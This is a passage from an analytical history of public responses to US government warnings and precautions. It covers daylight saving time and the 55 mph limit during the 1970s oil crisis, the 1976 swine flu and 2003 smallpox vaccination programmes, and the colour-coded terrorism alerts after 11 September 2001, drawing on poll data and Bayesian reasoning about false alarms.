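These answers do not measure belief that the shortage was contrived. Someone could blame Washington for bad planning without thinking that officials had invented the problem, and only 8% of respondents that winter said that the shortage was not a problem. A CBS–New York Times survey measured this belief more directly in 1977, after President Carter announced an energy programme. Resources for the Future's *Public Perceptions of the Energy Problem* reports that about half of Americans were convinced there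 was no real shortage, and some 60% thought the president was exaggerating. That was three years after the queues had gone, so it is a poor guide to opinion in 1974. Gallup found that 46% of people called the energy problem "very serious" in January 1974 and 44% did in the spring of 1977. Evidently many people could call the problem serious and still doubt the official account of it.

### Year-round daylight saving time

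On 6 January 1974 the country put its clocks forward an hour for a two-year trial. Officials hoped lighter evenings would save electricity, but the sun rose an hour later, in some areas as late as 9:30.

The often-cited fall in approval of year-round daylight saving time, from 79% in December to 42% in February, compares answers to two different questions. Medical Xpress (2022) takes the figures from a New York Times report of October 1974, and Lesley Kennedy, writing for History.com, attributes them to a University of Chicago survey. Murray and colleagues ran that survey, and their report shows that before the change, interviewers asked whether people would prefer daylight saving time all year. Almost 80% said yes. In February they asked how much people liked it, and the 42% is apparently the share who liked it very much or somewhat.

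A third question allows a fairer comparison. Interviewers asked whether people approved of year-round daylight saving time, disapproved of it, or did not care. They did not ask this in February, so the researchers estimated that month's answers from how liking and approving were related in the spring sample.

| Interviews | Approved | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| September and October 1973 | about 50% | about 25% |
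| Late October to late November 1973 | 60% | 15% |
| February 1974 (estimated) | 37% | 47% |
| Late March to mid-April 1974 | 45% | 37% |

On this measure, approval fell by 23 points but had partly recovered by April, when mornings were lighter. The famous figures are less misleading if people who did not care or did not know are excluded. Approval among the rest fell from 80% (60 out of 75) to 44% (37 out of 84).

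The polling company Roper also found a steep fall in support for year-round daylight saving time, from 73% in late 1973 to 30% in February and March 1974, according to a Washington Post article quoted by Daring Fireball (2021). Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really want full Daylight Savings Time?* (2022) cites a Harris poll from that March in which 43% called the change a bad idea and 19% a good one.

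The main complaint was that children were walking to school in the dark. Newspapers and broadcasters reported that cars had hit and killed several of them. Before the change, 7% of respondents named dark school mornings as a way the policy would be bad for the country; by spring, 50% did. The evidence that more children were dying was weak. Washingtonian (2022) reports a National Safety Council count of 20 deaths before sunrise, compared with 18 a year earlier. These numbers are so small that they presumably cover only schoolchildren. Murray and colleagues cite federal highway statistics suggesting that accidents to children on their way to school had fallen from the previous winter.

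Only 19% of people knew of extra problems for children in their own community, yet 71% thought the dark mornings had caused the accidents they heard about. Most people therefore learned about both the danger of the new clock time and the size of the oil shortage only from reports. But they experienced the dark mornings themselves, which probably made the reports of danger easier to believe.

The benefit was much harder to notice. Roger Sant, a federal energy official, claimed a 1% energy saving, or 20,000 to 30,000 tons of coal a day. In the autumn, after officials had publicised the expected savings, 40% of respondents named saving electricity as a way the policy would help the country. By spring only 5% did, while 46% mentioned recreation. Murray and colleagues found little change in people's own energy use. Some families probably used more gasoline, since 27% of those with children said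 they had sometimes driven a child to school because it was dark.

On 5 October 1974, President Ford signed an amendment restoring standard time for four months of the year, starting on 27 October. A House panel wrote that the energy savings "must be balanced against a majority of the public's distaste" for year-round daylight saving time. But in the latest Chicago interviews, more people had approved than disapproved, and those who disapproved mostly objected to the months from November to February. The Department of Transportation had included these results in its report to Congress, and the amendment ended daylight saving time for those months.

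Legislators might have expected the reversal, because during the Second World War about half of Americans supported year-round daylight saving time while the war lasted, but only about 15% wanted to keep it afterwards. People may also forget that they ever favoured such a measure. When interviewers asked respondents in the spring of 1974 what they had thought in December, the answers were much closer to their current opinions than to the opinions people had given in December.

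### The 55 mph speed limit

The speed limit was in force in every state by March 1974 and stayed popular for years, even though many drivers broke it. Congress later asked for a review, the Transportation Research Board's *55* (1984), in which a committee of 19 specialists collected Gallup polls on whether to keep the limit. Support was 73% in 1974 and never fell below 71% in five later polls up to 1982. The table compares the last three polls with the speeds that the states measured.

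| Year | Favoured keeping the limit | Rural Interstate traffic above 55 mph | All traffic above 55 mph on roads with that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 81% | 65.9% | 49.0% |
| 1981 | 75% | 67.6% | 48.5% |
| 1982 | 76% | 73.1% | 52.6% |

(States changed how they measured speed, which accounts for some of the increase in 1982.)

One explanation is that supporters of the 55 mph limit did not think they were breaking it. Most people expected the police to tolerate an extra five miles an hour. In a 1978 survey, only 18.5% wanted officers to ticket drivers as soon as they passed 55, while 69% would have waited until at least 60. In 1979, 72% of drivers on rural Interstates exceeded the limit, but 68% stayed within the expected tolerance, going no faster than 60.

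The other explanation is that pollsters counted each person once, while traffic engineers' counts gave more weight to people who drove more. Support for the limit was 89% among people who drove less than 2,000 miles a year and 54% among those who drove more than 30,000. One person who drives 30,000 miles a year drives as much as fifteen people who drive 2,000 each, so that person would be one of sixteen people in a poll of the group but account for half of its traffic.

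Both explanations could be true even if people answered the pollsters honestly, and people were fairly open about speeding. In 1979, 58% wanted a limit of exactly 55, but only 48% said they usually drove at 55 or less. They also did not seem to resent the police. In 1980, 44% thought enforcement was not strict enough and only 4% thought it was too strict.

State politicians were less supportive. Nevada reduced the total penalty for moderate speeding to $15 and classed the offence as wasting energy. Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states where more than half of the traffic broke the limit. By 1983, 37 states were over that threshold on their raw figures. Federal rules let states adjust the figures for faulty speedometers and sampling error, but the committee thought these adjustments were too generous.

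The limit nevertheless slowed drivers down. The average speed on rural Interstates fell from 65 mph in 1973 to 57.6 in 1974, and by 1983 it had risen only to 59.1. Road deaths fell by 9,100 in 1974, and the committee estimated that slower and more even speeds accounted for 3,000 to 5,000 of that drop and still saved 2,000 to 4,000 lives in 1983. The limit saved less than 2% of the fuel that highway traffic used. By then safety had replaced oil as the main argument for the limit, which helps explain why Congress did not let states raise it on rural Interstates until 1987, or on other major highways until 1995.

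The speed limit probably also lasted longer than winter daylight saving time because drivers could bend the rule. Those in a hurry could drive at 62 mph and usually get away with it, whereas parents had no way to avoid the later sunrise, although some schools did start later.

### Whether disbelief reduced conservation

Murray and colleagues did not ask people whether they thought the shortage was contrived, so their survey cannot show directly whether sceptics conserved less. But they found that whom people blamed was unrelated to anything else they measured, so those who blamed the oil companies were apparently no less likely to save energy than those who blamed Washington.

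Belief in the problem made some difference. Among people who had trouble getting gasoline, those who considered the shortage an important national problem were 1.25 times as likely to have cut their driving as those who did not. Among people who had no trouble, the ratio was 1.17. People who thought that individual consumers could solve the shortage were also more likely to drive less and turn off lights. *Speed Limit 55* (1977), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, likewise reports that drivers sped up once the public felt that the crisis had eased. But gasoline was also easier to buy by then, so the change in speeds does not show how much belief mattered on its own.

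The evidence that queues and expectations led people to drive less is somewhat stronger. In January and February, among people who had not yet had trouble getting gasoline, 75% of those who expected trouble within a year had cut their driving, compared with 53% of those who did not expect it. Belief in the problem made a smaller difference. Among people who had had trouble, expected more and thought the shortage important, 82% reported driving less, about twice the base rate of 41%.

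However, queues cannot explain why people cut back in the first weeks. In November and December, people who had no trouble getting gasoline were more likely to have cut back than those who had trouble. They may have been responding to the president's appeal, or they may have avoided trouble because they were already driving less.

The effect of prices is harder to judge. Households that heated with fuel oil, the fuel in shortest supply, were the most likely to turn down their thermostats, and no attitude measured in the survey predicted who did so. The researchers suspected that fuel oil had become relatively expensive, but they had no price data to test this and did not try to separate the effects of price from those of public appeals.

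Habit limited how much people changed, whatever they believed. They cut social and shopping trips but kept driving to work alone. They may also have overstated how much they cut back. In the survey, 64% of households with a car and a driver said they were driving less to save gasoline. But when interviewers asked city and suburban residents to list every trip they had made on a particular day, the number of car trips showed no clear decline. Shorter trips, seasonal changes, or people's wish to sound cooperative could explain the mismatch.

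Experience of the shortage also affected support for stricter measures. Opposition to gasoline rationing rose in early January, when senior officials spoke against it, and then fell steadily from the third week of the month as shortages spread. In December and January, people who had had trouble buying gasoline were no more likely than others to call rationing necessary, but by February they were more likely to. Official opinion seems to have mattered most when people knew about the shortage mainly from the news.

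## Vaccination against epidemics that did not come: swine flu in 1976 and smallpox in 2003

The rubber and oil shortages were real, though some Americans doubted them. In 1976 and 2003, however, the federal government asked people to accept vaccines against epidemics that never came.

### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training centre in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go into hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency in Atlanta, identified swine flu in samples from him and three other men. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg used official files and interviews to reconstruct what followed. The health secretary who had inherited the vaccination programme had asked them to write it.

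The virus had apparently passed from person to person, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then circulating, and leading specialists believed a pandemic always followed such a change. They also thought a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans.

Thirteen recruits had fallen ill with swine flu. Blood tests suggested that many more had caught it without becoming seriously ill. Neustadt and Fineberg put the number at up to 500, while *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts it at more than 200. David Sencer was director of the CDC in 1976, and Donald Millar managed the vaccination effort there. But by early March, investigators had found no spread elsewhere in New Jersey, at other Army camps or abroad.

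### From a small chance to a certainty

The CDC's outside vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they revealed these figures only when Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed them later. They thought of the numbers as personal judgement, not science, and did not debate them at the meeting. They agreed that manufacturers should start making vaccine. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to people, but nobody answered him.

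Sencer then wrote a memorandum for the president that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommended a $134 million plan to immunise 213 million people in three months. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs, which they had to order within about two weeks. Sencer set the same deadline for deciding whether to vaccinate, although no one would need an injection for months. Most of the advisers had thought on 10 March that there would probably be no pandemic, but after meeting Sencer on 15 March, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

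President Ford's aides warned him that he would suffer politically whether or not a pandemic came. Voters would have sore arms in October if it did not, and would blame him for doing too little if it did. One participant also thought Ford could not safely refuse the vaccination program, because the memorandum would leak.

On 24 March Ford asked a group of scientists for a show of hands on whether to go ahead. Every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none, though one of those present later regretted keeping quiet. Ford then announced, with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him, that he wanted enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child". Salk and Sabin had developed competing polio vaccines and were well-known opponents, so their agreement was a strong elite cue. CBS viewers heard a conflicting cue that evening. The network's correspondent, whose sources included people at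 the CDC, reported that some doctors and officials privately thought the programme premature.

By June no new outbreak had appeared, and Sabin wanted to stockpile the vaccine and train volunteers to give it quickly if the virus returned. Sencer's staff raised the serious objection that flu could cross the country by air in days, while clinics would need weeks to vaccinate people and each injection took two weeks to give immunity. But field trials had shown that a single dose worked poorly in children, the main spreaders of flu in past pandemics, so the programme would have to leave most of them out.

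In July Ford asked whether anything had changed since March. Theodore Cooper, the senior health official under Mathews, said that nothing had, and that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. By then most specialists thought the odds were falling every week, but as Neustadt and Fineberg point out, a probability described only as "unknown" could not be revised downward.

The advisers could have revised even a rough estimate of the risk after a quiet spring. Suppose they had told Ford in March that the chance of a pandemic was 10%, and that a virus heading for a pandemic had one chance in four of going unnoticed until July. Out of 1,000 such alarms, 100 would lead to a pandemic, and 25 of those would still look quiet in July, as would all 900 false alarms. The chance of a pandemic after a quiet spring would then be 25 in 925, or about 3%.

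### The insurers and the liability law

In late June the insurance industry refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, and the manufacturers refused to bottle it without coverage. The insurers mainly feared the cost of defending lawsuits, including groundless ones, if 200 million people got the vaccine at the government's urging; they did not claim that it was especially dangerous. Two years earlier a court had upheld a $200,000 award against the maker of a polio vaccine, although experts had testified that the vaccine did not cause the child's illness.

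Congress had little sympathy for the companies until early August, when newspapers reported a deadly respiratory disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For four days swine flu seemed a possible cause. The CDC ruled it out on 5 August, but the bill was already moving through Congress, and Ford signed it a week later. Under the new law, anyone injured by the vaccine would claim against the federal government, which could try to recover the money from a negligent manufacturer.

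Sencer and Millar later thought that this law had undermined confidence in the vaccine, according to Klein, writing for History.com. That is plausible, since most people would take an insurer's refusal as a sign of danger, but it is hard to check without comparable polls from before and after. In a Gallup poll published on 31 August, 93% of Americans had heard of the programme and 53% intended to be vaccinated. Cooper had told Congress that he wanted to reach 95%.

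### Vaccination and the halt

Swine flu vaccination began on 1 October 1976. Ten days later, three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died shortly after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Nine states suspended vaccination, and reporters began counting deaths across the country. Millar explained that among people aged 70 to 74, about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a flu shot. His explanation was good but came too late. Officials had expected such coincidences but had not warned the public, partly because they feared that fewer people would get vaccinated.

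From mid-October, polls showed a gradual fall in the share of people who intended to be vaccinated. Yet the number of people vaccinated each week rose from 2.4 million in the week of the Pittsburgh deaths to 6.4 million in the second week of November, as more states got their clinics running. By the second week of December it had fallen to 2.3 million. The polls may exaggerate the loss of support. If pollsters asked only about future plans, the share would have fallen as willing people got their shots.

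More than 40 million civilians got the vaccine in two and a half months, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Some small states vaccinated 80% of adults, while other places vaccinated no more than 10%. Despite the deaths, Pittsburgh vaccinated nearly 43% of its adults, compared with 23% in Philadelphia. Neustadt and Fineberg suspected that much depended on whether somebody in the local health department believed in the threat, but they admitted their evidence was thin.

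In the third week of November, a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal nerve disorder that causes spreading paralysis. The doctor had just learned of a possible link between vaccination and the syndrome from an educational cassette. The CDC physician who took the call showed no interest in a single case, but within about a week more cases were reported from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. Officials could not put the risk on a consent form until they knew how large it was. They suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed.

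By January the CDC's data suggested that vaccinated people were eleven times as likely to develop the syndrome as the unvaccinated. The risk was about one case per 105,000 vaccinations, and the risk of death was about 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, that comes to roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. Later studies put the excess at a similar rate, about one case per 100,000.

### Smallpox and the health workers who declined

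President George W. Bush announced a smallpox vaccination programme on 13 December 2002, after the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001. Smallpox no longer existed in nature, but officials feared that an attacker might release stored virus. In June, the CDC's advisers had recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 health workers. In October they raised this to 500,000, based on about 100 people at each of 5,100 hospitals, which their chairman called a "back-of-the-envelope" figure. The administration planned to offer the vaccine to as many as 10 million health and emergency workers, and then to members of the public who insisted on it.

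By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 people had volunteered for and received the smallpox vaccine, under 8% of the target for the first phase. The armed forces required about 500,000 personnel to have it, according to HealthDay's *Panel* (2003).

The poor turnout was surprising because, in surveys in 2002, most health workers and officials had said they would accept vaccination if chosen for a response team. But they were answering a question about a small programme, before anyone had asked them to be vaccinated. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), an outside review for the government, concluded that health workers knew the vaccine's risks but had too little information about the danger it was meant to prevent.

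Bush had said repeatedly that he had no information that an attack was imminent. Doctors who had to explain the reasons for a procedure to their patients expected to be given reasons too. *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, a chapter of the same Institute of Medicine review, quotes one clinician who objected to a president or secretary of state simply saying, "I'm worried about this; trust me".

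Soon after smallpox vaccination began, some recipients developed inflammation of the heart, which doctors had not expected from the vaccine's history. In March 2003 the CDC advised people with heart disease not to have the vaccine. By October there had been 21 cases of inflammation among about 38,000 vaccinated civilians, or roughly one in 1,800. Volunteers also had no dedicated compensation scheme for injuries until Congress created one in April. The Service Employees International Union, which represented many hospital workers, had asked for a delay until workers had better protection.

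Hospitals could also decline early vaccination and still prepare for an outbreak. One university health system decided to plan for an emergency but vaccinate staff only after a smallpox case anywhere in the world, an official warning of a serious risk, or the discovery of virus outside the two approved stores. This was a practical answer to the question Alexander had asked in 1976. Waiting made more sense for smallpox than for flu because smallpox vaccine can still protect people vaccinated within a few days of exposure.

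Expertise therefore made people quicker to notice that the government had given a conclusion without the evidence for it, rather than more willing to follow its lead. Some wondered whether the evidence was secret. The president of a large hospital system told the reviewers that his staff had worried about a weaponised product that nobody was telling them about, but he still did not feel able to justify vaccinating even a core group of 100.

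The final smallpox vaccination plan went beyond what the CDC's advisers had recommended, and the Institute of Medicine found that officials above the CDC had apparently limited what the agency could say. State health officials asked for the reasoning behind the plan months after vaccination began and, as far as the Institute knew, never received it. The programme also took staff away from other work. In a March 2003 survey of local health agencies, 79% said it had harmed their preparations for other kinds of biological attack.

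In June 2003 the CDC's advisers recommended ending the vaccinations. No smallpox attack came, and by 2005 nobody had assessed whether the country was better prepared for one.

### Judging a precaution when nothing happens

When a feared event does not happen, the public cannot easily tell whether the precaution worked or was never needed. People can identify those harmed by the precaution but not those it saved. If the swine flu vaccine had stopped an epidemic in the autumn of 1976, newspaper readers that Christmas would still have read that there was no swine flu and that some people had been paralysed after a flu shot.

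Comparison with places or times without a precaution can sometimes show whether it prevented an epidemic, as it does here. Swine flu did not spread from February to October, before the vaccine was available outside trials, or in countries that vaccinated few people or none. Vaccinating 40,000 volunteers against smallpox could not have prevented an epidemic in a country of nearly 300 million. Since neither programme prevented the event that officials feared, the public's reaction is evidence of how people respond to false alarms. It does not show how they would treat a precaution that had succeeded without their knowing it.

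Vaccinating against an epidemic that never comes can still have been a reasonable decision. Reuel Stallones, one of the advisers in 1976, used a grid to explain the reasoning at the advisers' meeting to Neustadt and Fineberg.

| | Pandemic | No pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| **Vaccination programme** | Public health protected | No harm to public health |
| **No programme** | Avoidable deaths | No harm to public health |

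By this reasoning, the government had to vaccinate because only inaction could lead to disaster. The top right-hand box wrongly treats a vaccination programme without a pandemic as harmless. The advisers privately considered that outcome at least four times as likely as a pandemic, and officials had prepared for it least.

Vaccination was still reasonable with the true harms in that box. The 1918 pandemic killed more than 400 in every 100,000 Americans, while the vaccine carried a 1-in-2-million risk of death. Even a chance of about 1 in 8,000 of another 1918 would therefore have justified vaccination, if the vaccine worked perfectly and only deaths mattered. The real threshold was higher, because antibiotics would have kept the death toll below that of 1918. A better criticism is that the government did not have to decide in March whether to vaccinate. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that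 it should have ordered the vaccine at once and announced a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Several sceptical state officials claimed that they could have vaccinated everyone within two months of such an outbreak. Nobody tested this, and two months would have been too slow if Sencer was right about air travel.

### Whether 1976 damaged trust for years

Writers often say that the swine flu programme put Americans off vaccination for a long time. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* repeats the claim that it "triggered an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". To show this, researchers would need surveys that asked the same questions about vaccines before 1976 and for years afterwards, and a way to separate the programme's effect from the general loss of trust in government after Vietnam and Watergate.

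The polls of 1976 covered only one vaccine over a few months. Before vaccination began, only about half of Americans said they planned to have it, and that share fell during the autumn. The polls did not measure attitudes to flu shots in later years or to other vaccines, such as measles. Neustadt and Fineberg, writing a little over a year after the halt, said that "nobody has good information" about the effect on the general public. They thought it was probably small and possibly even favourable, because millions of people had heard of flu shots for the first time.

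The claim that the smallpox programme eroded the credibility of federal health officials has a similar weakness. HealthDay (2005) attributed it to Brian Strom, who chaired the Institute of Medicine's committee. His committee had good evidence that many health workers and local officials were frustrated with the CDC, but that evidence did not include measurements of public trust before and after the programme.

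There is better evidence that the swine flu programme hurt the CDC's standing among people who dealt with the agency professionally, and most Americans would hear about the next epidemic from people like these. Neustadt and Fineberg found that doctors in medical schools, journalists and members of Congress overwhelmingly remembered the programme as a fiasco or a disaster. A television science reporter told them that his colleagues had considered the CDC almost the last federal agency above suspicion, but that it had now "lost its innocence". When the government proposed a modest flu programme in 1978, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came from "the same folks who brought us swine flu".

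## The rally after 11 September 2001 and the colour-coded terrorism alerts

After al Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush received the largest rally in approval that pollsters have ever recorded. By December 2002, when he announced the smallpox programme, his approval had fallen a long way, to about six in ten Americans. For years after the attacks, his administration asked Americans to stay ready for another one that only intelligence agencies could detect in advance.

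### How long the rally lasted

In a Gallup poll that ended the day before the attacks, 51% of Americans approved of Bush's performance. His approval rose to 86% on 14 and 15 September and to 90% a week later, after he had addressed Congress. That is the highest rating Gallup has measured for any president. Gallup's *Despite Recent Lows Bush Approval Average Midrange* reports that his rating stayed above 80% for nearly six months and above 70% for ten months.

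Most of the new support for President Bush came from Democrats and independents. Hetherington and Nelson compare polls from a month before the attacks and from 21 September. Approval rose from 28% to 84% among Democrats and from 53% to 91% among independents. Among Republicans it had little room to rise, and went from 89% to 98%. By October 2002 approval had fallen to 45% among Democrats but was still 95% among Republicans.

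Bush's approval rating did not drop below its pre-attack level until 19–21 September 2003, when Gallup measured it at 50%. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Falls to Pre-9/11 Approval Rating*, the Republican pollster Bill McInturff found that every earlier president who had such a boost had lost it within 46 weeks.

Two years is probably too long an estimate for a single rally. The 51% was a low starting point, because Bush's approval had been sliding from 57% in Gallup's mid-August 2001 poll. Gallup's *Most Recent Quarter a Low Mark for Bush Presidency* reports averages of 58.4% and 55.8% for his first two quarters in office. By that standard he was back to normal early in 2003, when his rating reached 58%. The invasion of Iraq then gave him a second rally, to 71%, which kept him above 51% for several more months.

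The rally also extended to other parts of the government. Moore's *Confidence in Leaders* reports record approval of Congress and strong support for other agencies. But general trust in government fell much sooner than approval of the president. In March 2001, 30% of Americans said they trusted the government to do what was right always or most of the time. Two weeks after the attacks 64% did, although they had exposed a serious failure of intelligence and security. The share fell to 49% by December, held steady until April, and dropped another 13 points by July 2002, when Bush's approval was still around 70%. A government that judged public trust by the president's popularity that summer would have badly overestimated it.

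Few terrorist attacks change opinion as much as those of 11 September did. Amélie Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (2023) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of more than 300 studies, with over 400,000 respondents, to estimate average effects. It found that terrorism is associated with more support for leaders and institutions, more conservative views and more hostility to outsiders, but that these effects are small. An average over attacks of every size is a poor guide to the effect of one that killed nearly 3,000 people. But it does suggest that a government should not expect the response of September 2001 after an ordinary attack, let alone after a warning of one.

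### Giving up liberties

In the months after the attacks, Congress widened the government's surveillance powers, and many Americans seemed willing to accept this. Darren Davis and Brian Silver studied this willingness in *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004), using a national survey from November 2001 to January 2002. They asked people to choose between protecting a particular liberty and allowing a measure meant to make the country safer.

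People who felt more threatened were less supportive of civil liberties, but those with little trust in the government were reluctant to give up liberties however threatened they felt. Two people equally afraid of another hijacking could disagree about wiretaps because one was more confident than the other that the government would use them to find hijackers. Black Americans were much less willing than white or Hispanic Americans to trade liberty for security, even after Davis and Silver allowed for other differences. Liberals were also less willing than conservatives, but the gap narrowed when both groups felt highly threatened.

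If this is right, frightening people is a poor way to win over those who distrust the government. It also implies that consent should weaken as either fear or trust declines, though a single survey cannot test this. Trust had fallen almost to its old level by the summer of 2002.

The Pew Research Center asked repeatedly whether the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. In September 2001, 55% said yes and 35% said no. By July 2004 the answers had reversed, with 38% saying yes and 56% no. They had changed little by August 2011, when 40% said yes and 54% no.

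However, Pew asked whether a sacrifice was necessary, and people may think a sacrifice necessary without being willing to make it. The answers also don't show whether support fell because of lower fear or lower trust, since both declined over the same years. Congress still renewed most of the new powers in 2006. Ordinary citizens hardly noticed the renewal because wiretaps, unlike petrol coupons or dark mornings, had no effect on them that they could see.

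### Five colours

In the months after the 11 September attacks, several officials and agencies warned of further attacks, and people complained that the warnings were too general to be useful. Tom Ridge, who directed homeland security from the White House, promised a standard system. On 12 March 2002 he announced the Homeland Security Advisory System, which had five levels.

The following table gives examples of the measures for federal agencies at each level, from the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008).

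| Level | Stated risk of attack | Examples of measures for federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Red (severe) | Severe | Close public and government buildings; redirect transport |
| Orange (high) | High | Admit only essential staff to buildings; move or cancel public events if necessary |
| Yellow (elevated) | Significant | Watch critical places more closely; coordinate emergency plans |
| Blue (guarded) | General | Check emergency communications; review procedures |
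| Green (low) | Low | Train staff; assess buildings for weaknesses |

These measures were mandatory only for federal agencies, even though states, cities and companies employed most of the police officers, firefighters and guards who would have to respond to an attack.

Officials gave the public much less to do. During orange alerts Ridge told people to carry on with their plans, stay alert and report anything suspicious. But a federal guide for citizens recommended that they avoid famous or symbolic places and take care when travelling, so a family planning to visit the Statue of Liberty could have been unsure which advice to follow. In 2004 Kenneth Allen, who directed the non-profit Partnership for Public Warning, asked Congress why nobody needed to change what they were doing if the threat was credible and serious.

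At first the Attorney General set the alert level. From early 2003 Ridge set it as head of the new Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the Homeland Security Council, a group of cabinet members and agency heads. If they could not agree, the president decided. Officials were supposed to consider how credible, specific and imminent a threat was and how much harm it could do, but nobody had specified how much evidence each colour required. The department told Congress's auditors that it used "no explicit criteria" and that its decisions were partly subjective (Yim, 2004, *Homeland Security*).

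This vagueness was a choice, since a federal plan from January 2001 had described in detail what kinds of intelligence would trigger each level of alert. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007), the fullest study of the system's failure, also found that the system's designers had intended to fill in the details. Agencies and local officials were to have a year to say what they would do at each colour, and the council would then adjust the levels to produce the responses it wanted. Almost none sent in a plan, because they were busy and presumably each expected somebody else to do it.

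### Why the level stayed at yellow or orange

The government never used green or blue. It raised the whole country from yellow to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, for between ten days and about a month each time. Later alerts covered only part of the economy. They applied to financial institutions in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington in August 2004, to public transport after the London bombings of July 2005, and to aviation in August 2006, when British police broke up a plot to bomb airliners. The last of these was the only red alert, and it applied to flights. (The Congressional Research Service counts seven increases to orange and Shapiro and Cohen count eight, probably because they include the move from red to orange that followed.)

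Red was too disruptive to use often, since it meant closing public buildings and might cause panic. In February 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, the administration lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could return to orange when the war began. An anonymous official told reporters that this would avoid having to declare red, so people who took the change as information about al Qaeda were misled. The level returned to orange seventeen days later.

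Nobody seems to have explained as openly why the level never fell to blue. One likely reason is that whoever announced that the danger had passed would take the blame if an attack followed and get little credit if none did. President Ford's aides had described a similar imbalance over swine flu.

Because only two of the five levels were in use for the country as a whole, officials could tell the public only that the danger was higher than usual or had returned to its usual level. That usual level was already an elevated risk, with no foreseeable end.

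### What officials lacked

Yim, who managed homeland security work for the auditors, testified in March 2004, after the fifth orange alert. His office had asked federal agencies what would have helped them respond. All 15 that replied wanted to know when an attack might come. Fourteen wanted details of the region, industry, site or event at risk, and the same number wanted recommended measures for preventing an attack. If federal agencies found the alerts hard to act on, small-town police probably found them harder.

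Some police chiefs received official notice of changes in the alert level late or not at all. The chief in Portland, Maine, told senators that he learned of changes from CNN and heard officially from the state eight hours later. The chief in Dover, Delaware, said his department had never received official notice.

Alerts were also costly for local governments. A survey of 145 cities put their extra spending at $70 million a week during heightened alerts. Many communities with no obvious target paid for guards and overtime, at least at first. Phoenix put its police on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, but not for later ones. Utah raised its own alert level the first time but stayed at yellow during later alerts.

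Shapiro and Cohen treat cases like these as evidence of falling confidence, although they acknowledge that it is anecdotal. Lack of money could explain some of the change even if confidence had not fallen, because a police chief who believed the fourth alert might still have had no overtime budget left.

The evidence on the general public comes from a few polls by different organisations. In March 2003, 73% of respondents could correctly name the current alert level, so the announcements were reaching people. In polls from the same period, 57% thought the system provided useful information and 9% said they had changed their daily routine in response to an alert. It is hard to treat the 9% as a measure of compliance, because Ridge had told people to go about their business. We also cannot tell from these figures how quickly people stopped paying attention, since no pollster seems to have asked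 the same question before and after several alerts.

### Why an alert loses credibility

Shapiro and Cohen explain the loss of credibility with Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let A be an attack and B an alert. Then

P(A given B) = P(A) × P(B given A) / P(B).

The chance of an attack after an alert is the chance before the alert, multiplied by the chance that the government would issue an alert before a real attack, and divided by the chance that it would issue one whether or not an attack was coming. False alarms increase this last chance, so they make each alert less informative.

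Suppose a shopping-centre manager puts the chance of an attack somewhere in the country next month at 1%. She thinks the government would issue an alert before 80% of attacks, but also in 5% of months without an attack. When an alert comes, she should raise her estimate to about 14%. After a few alerts with no attack, she decides that the government issues them in 20% of months without an attack. The next alert should raise her estimate only to about 4%.

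She also has to consider whether the attackers would choose her building. If there are 1,000 equally likely targets, even the 14% gives her a risk of about 1 in 7,000, which hardly justifies hiring more guards. If the government has named five buildings, including hers, her risk is about 1 in 36.

An alert that prevents an attack makes this problem worse. Terrorists may see the extra guards and give up, but the manager sees only an alert and no attack. Newspaper readers in 1976 likewise could not have told a successful vaccination campaign from a needless one. Officials could announce that they had stopped a plot, but politicians have an obvious reason to claim success whether or not they had any. No orange alert ended with an announcement that police had broken up a terrorist cell.

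Some experts whom Yim cites think false alarms do not have to destroy a warning system. Baruch Fischhoff, who studies decision-making, and the Partnership for Public Warning argued that people lose faith when nobody explains a false alarm to them. If officials explain beforehand why uncertain evidence produces some false alarms, an alert without an attack need not look like incompetence.

The two views are compatible. In the example, the manager lowered her opinion of the alerts because she had no other way to judge them. If officials had told her what they had feared and why the danger had passed, she might have concluded that the alert was sensible. But the Homeland Security Department never explained the sources or quality of the intelligence behind its alerts. It often could not do so without exposing an informant, so Fischhoff's advice was harder to follow for terrorism than for hurricanes.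 (A later section on Ukraine deals with measured responses to repeated alerts.)

The department tried to fix the problem in September 2003 by deciding to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil. It broke this rule in July 2005, when Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, raised the level for public transport to orange while saying that he had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. He lowered it a month later, citing the lack of specific threats.

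### The suspicion of politics

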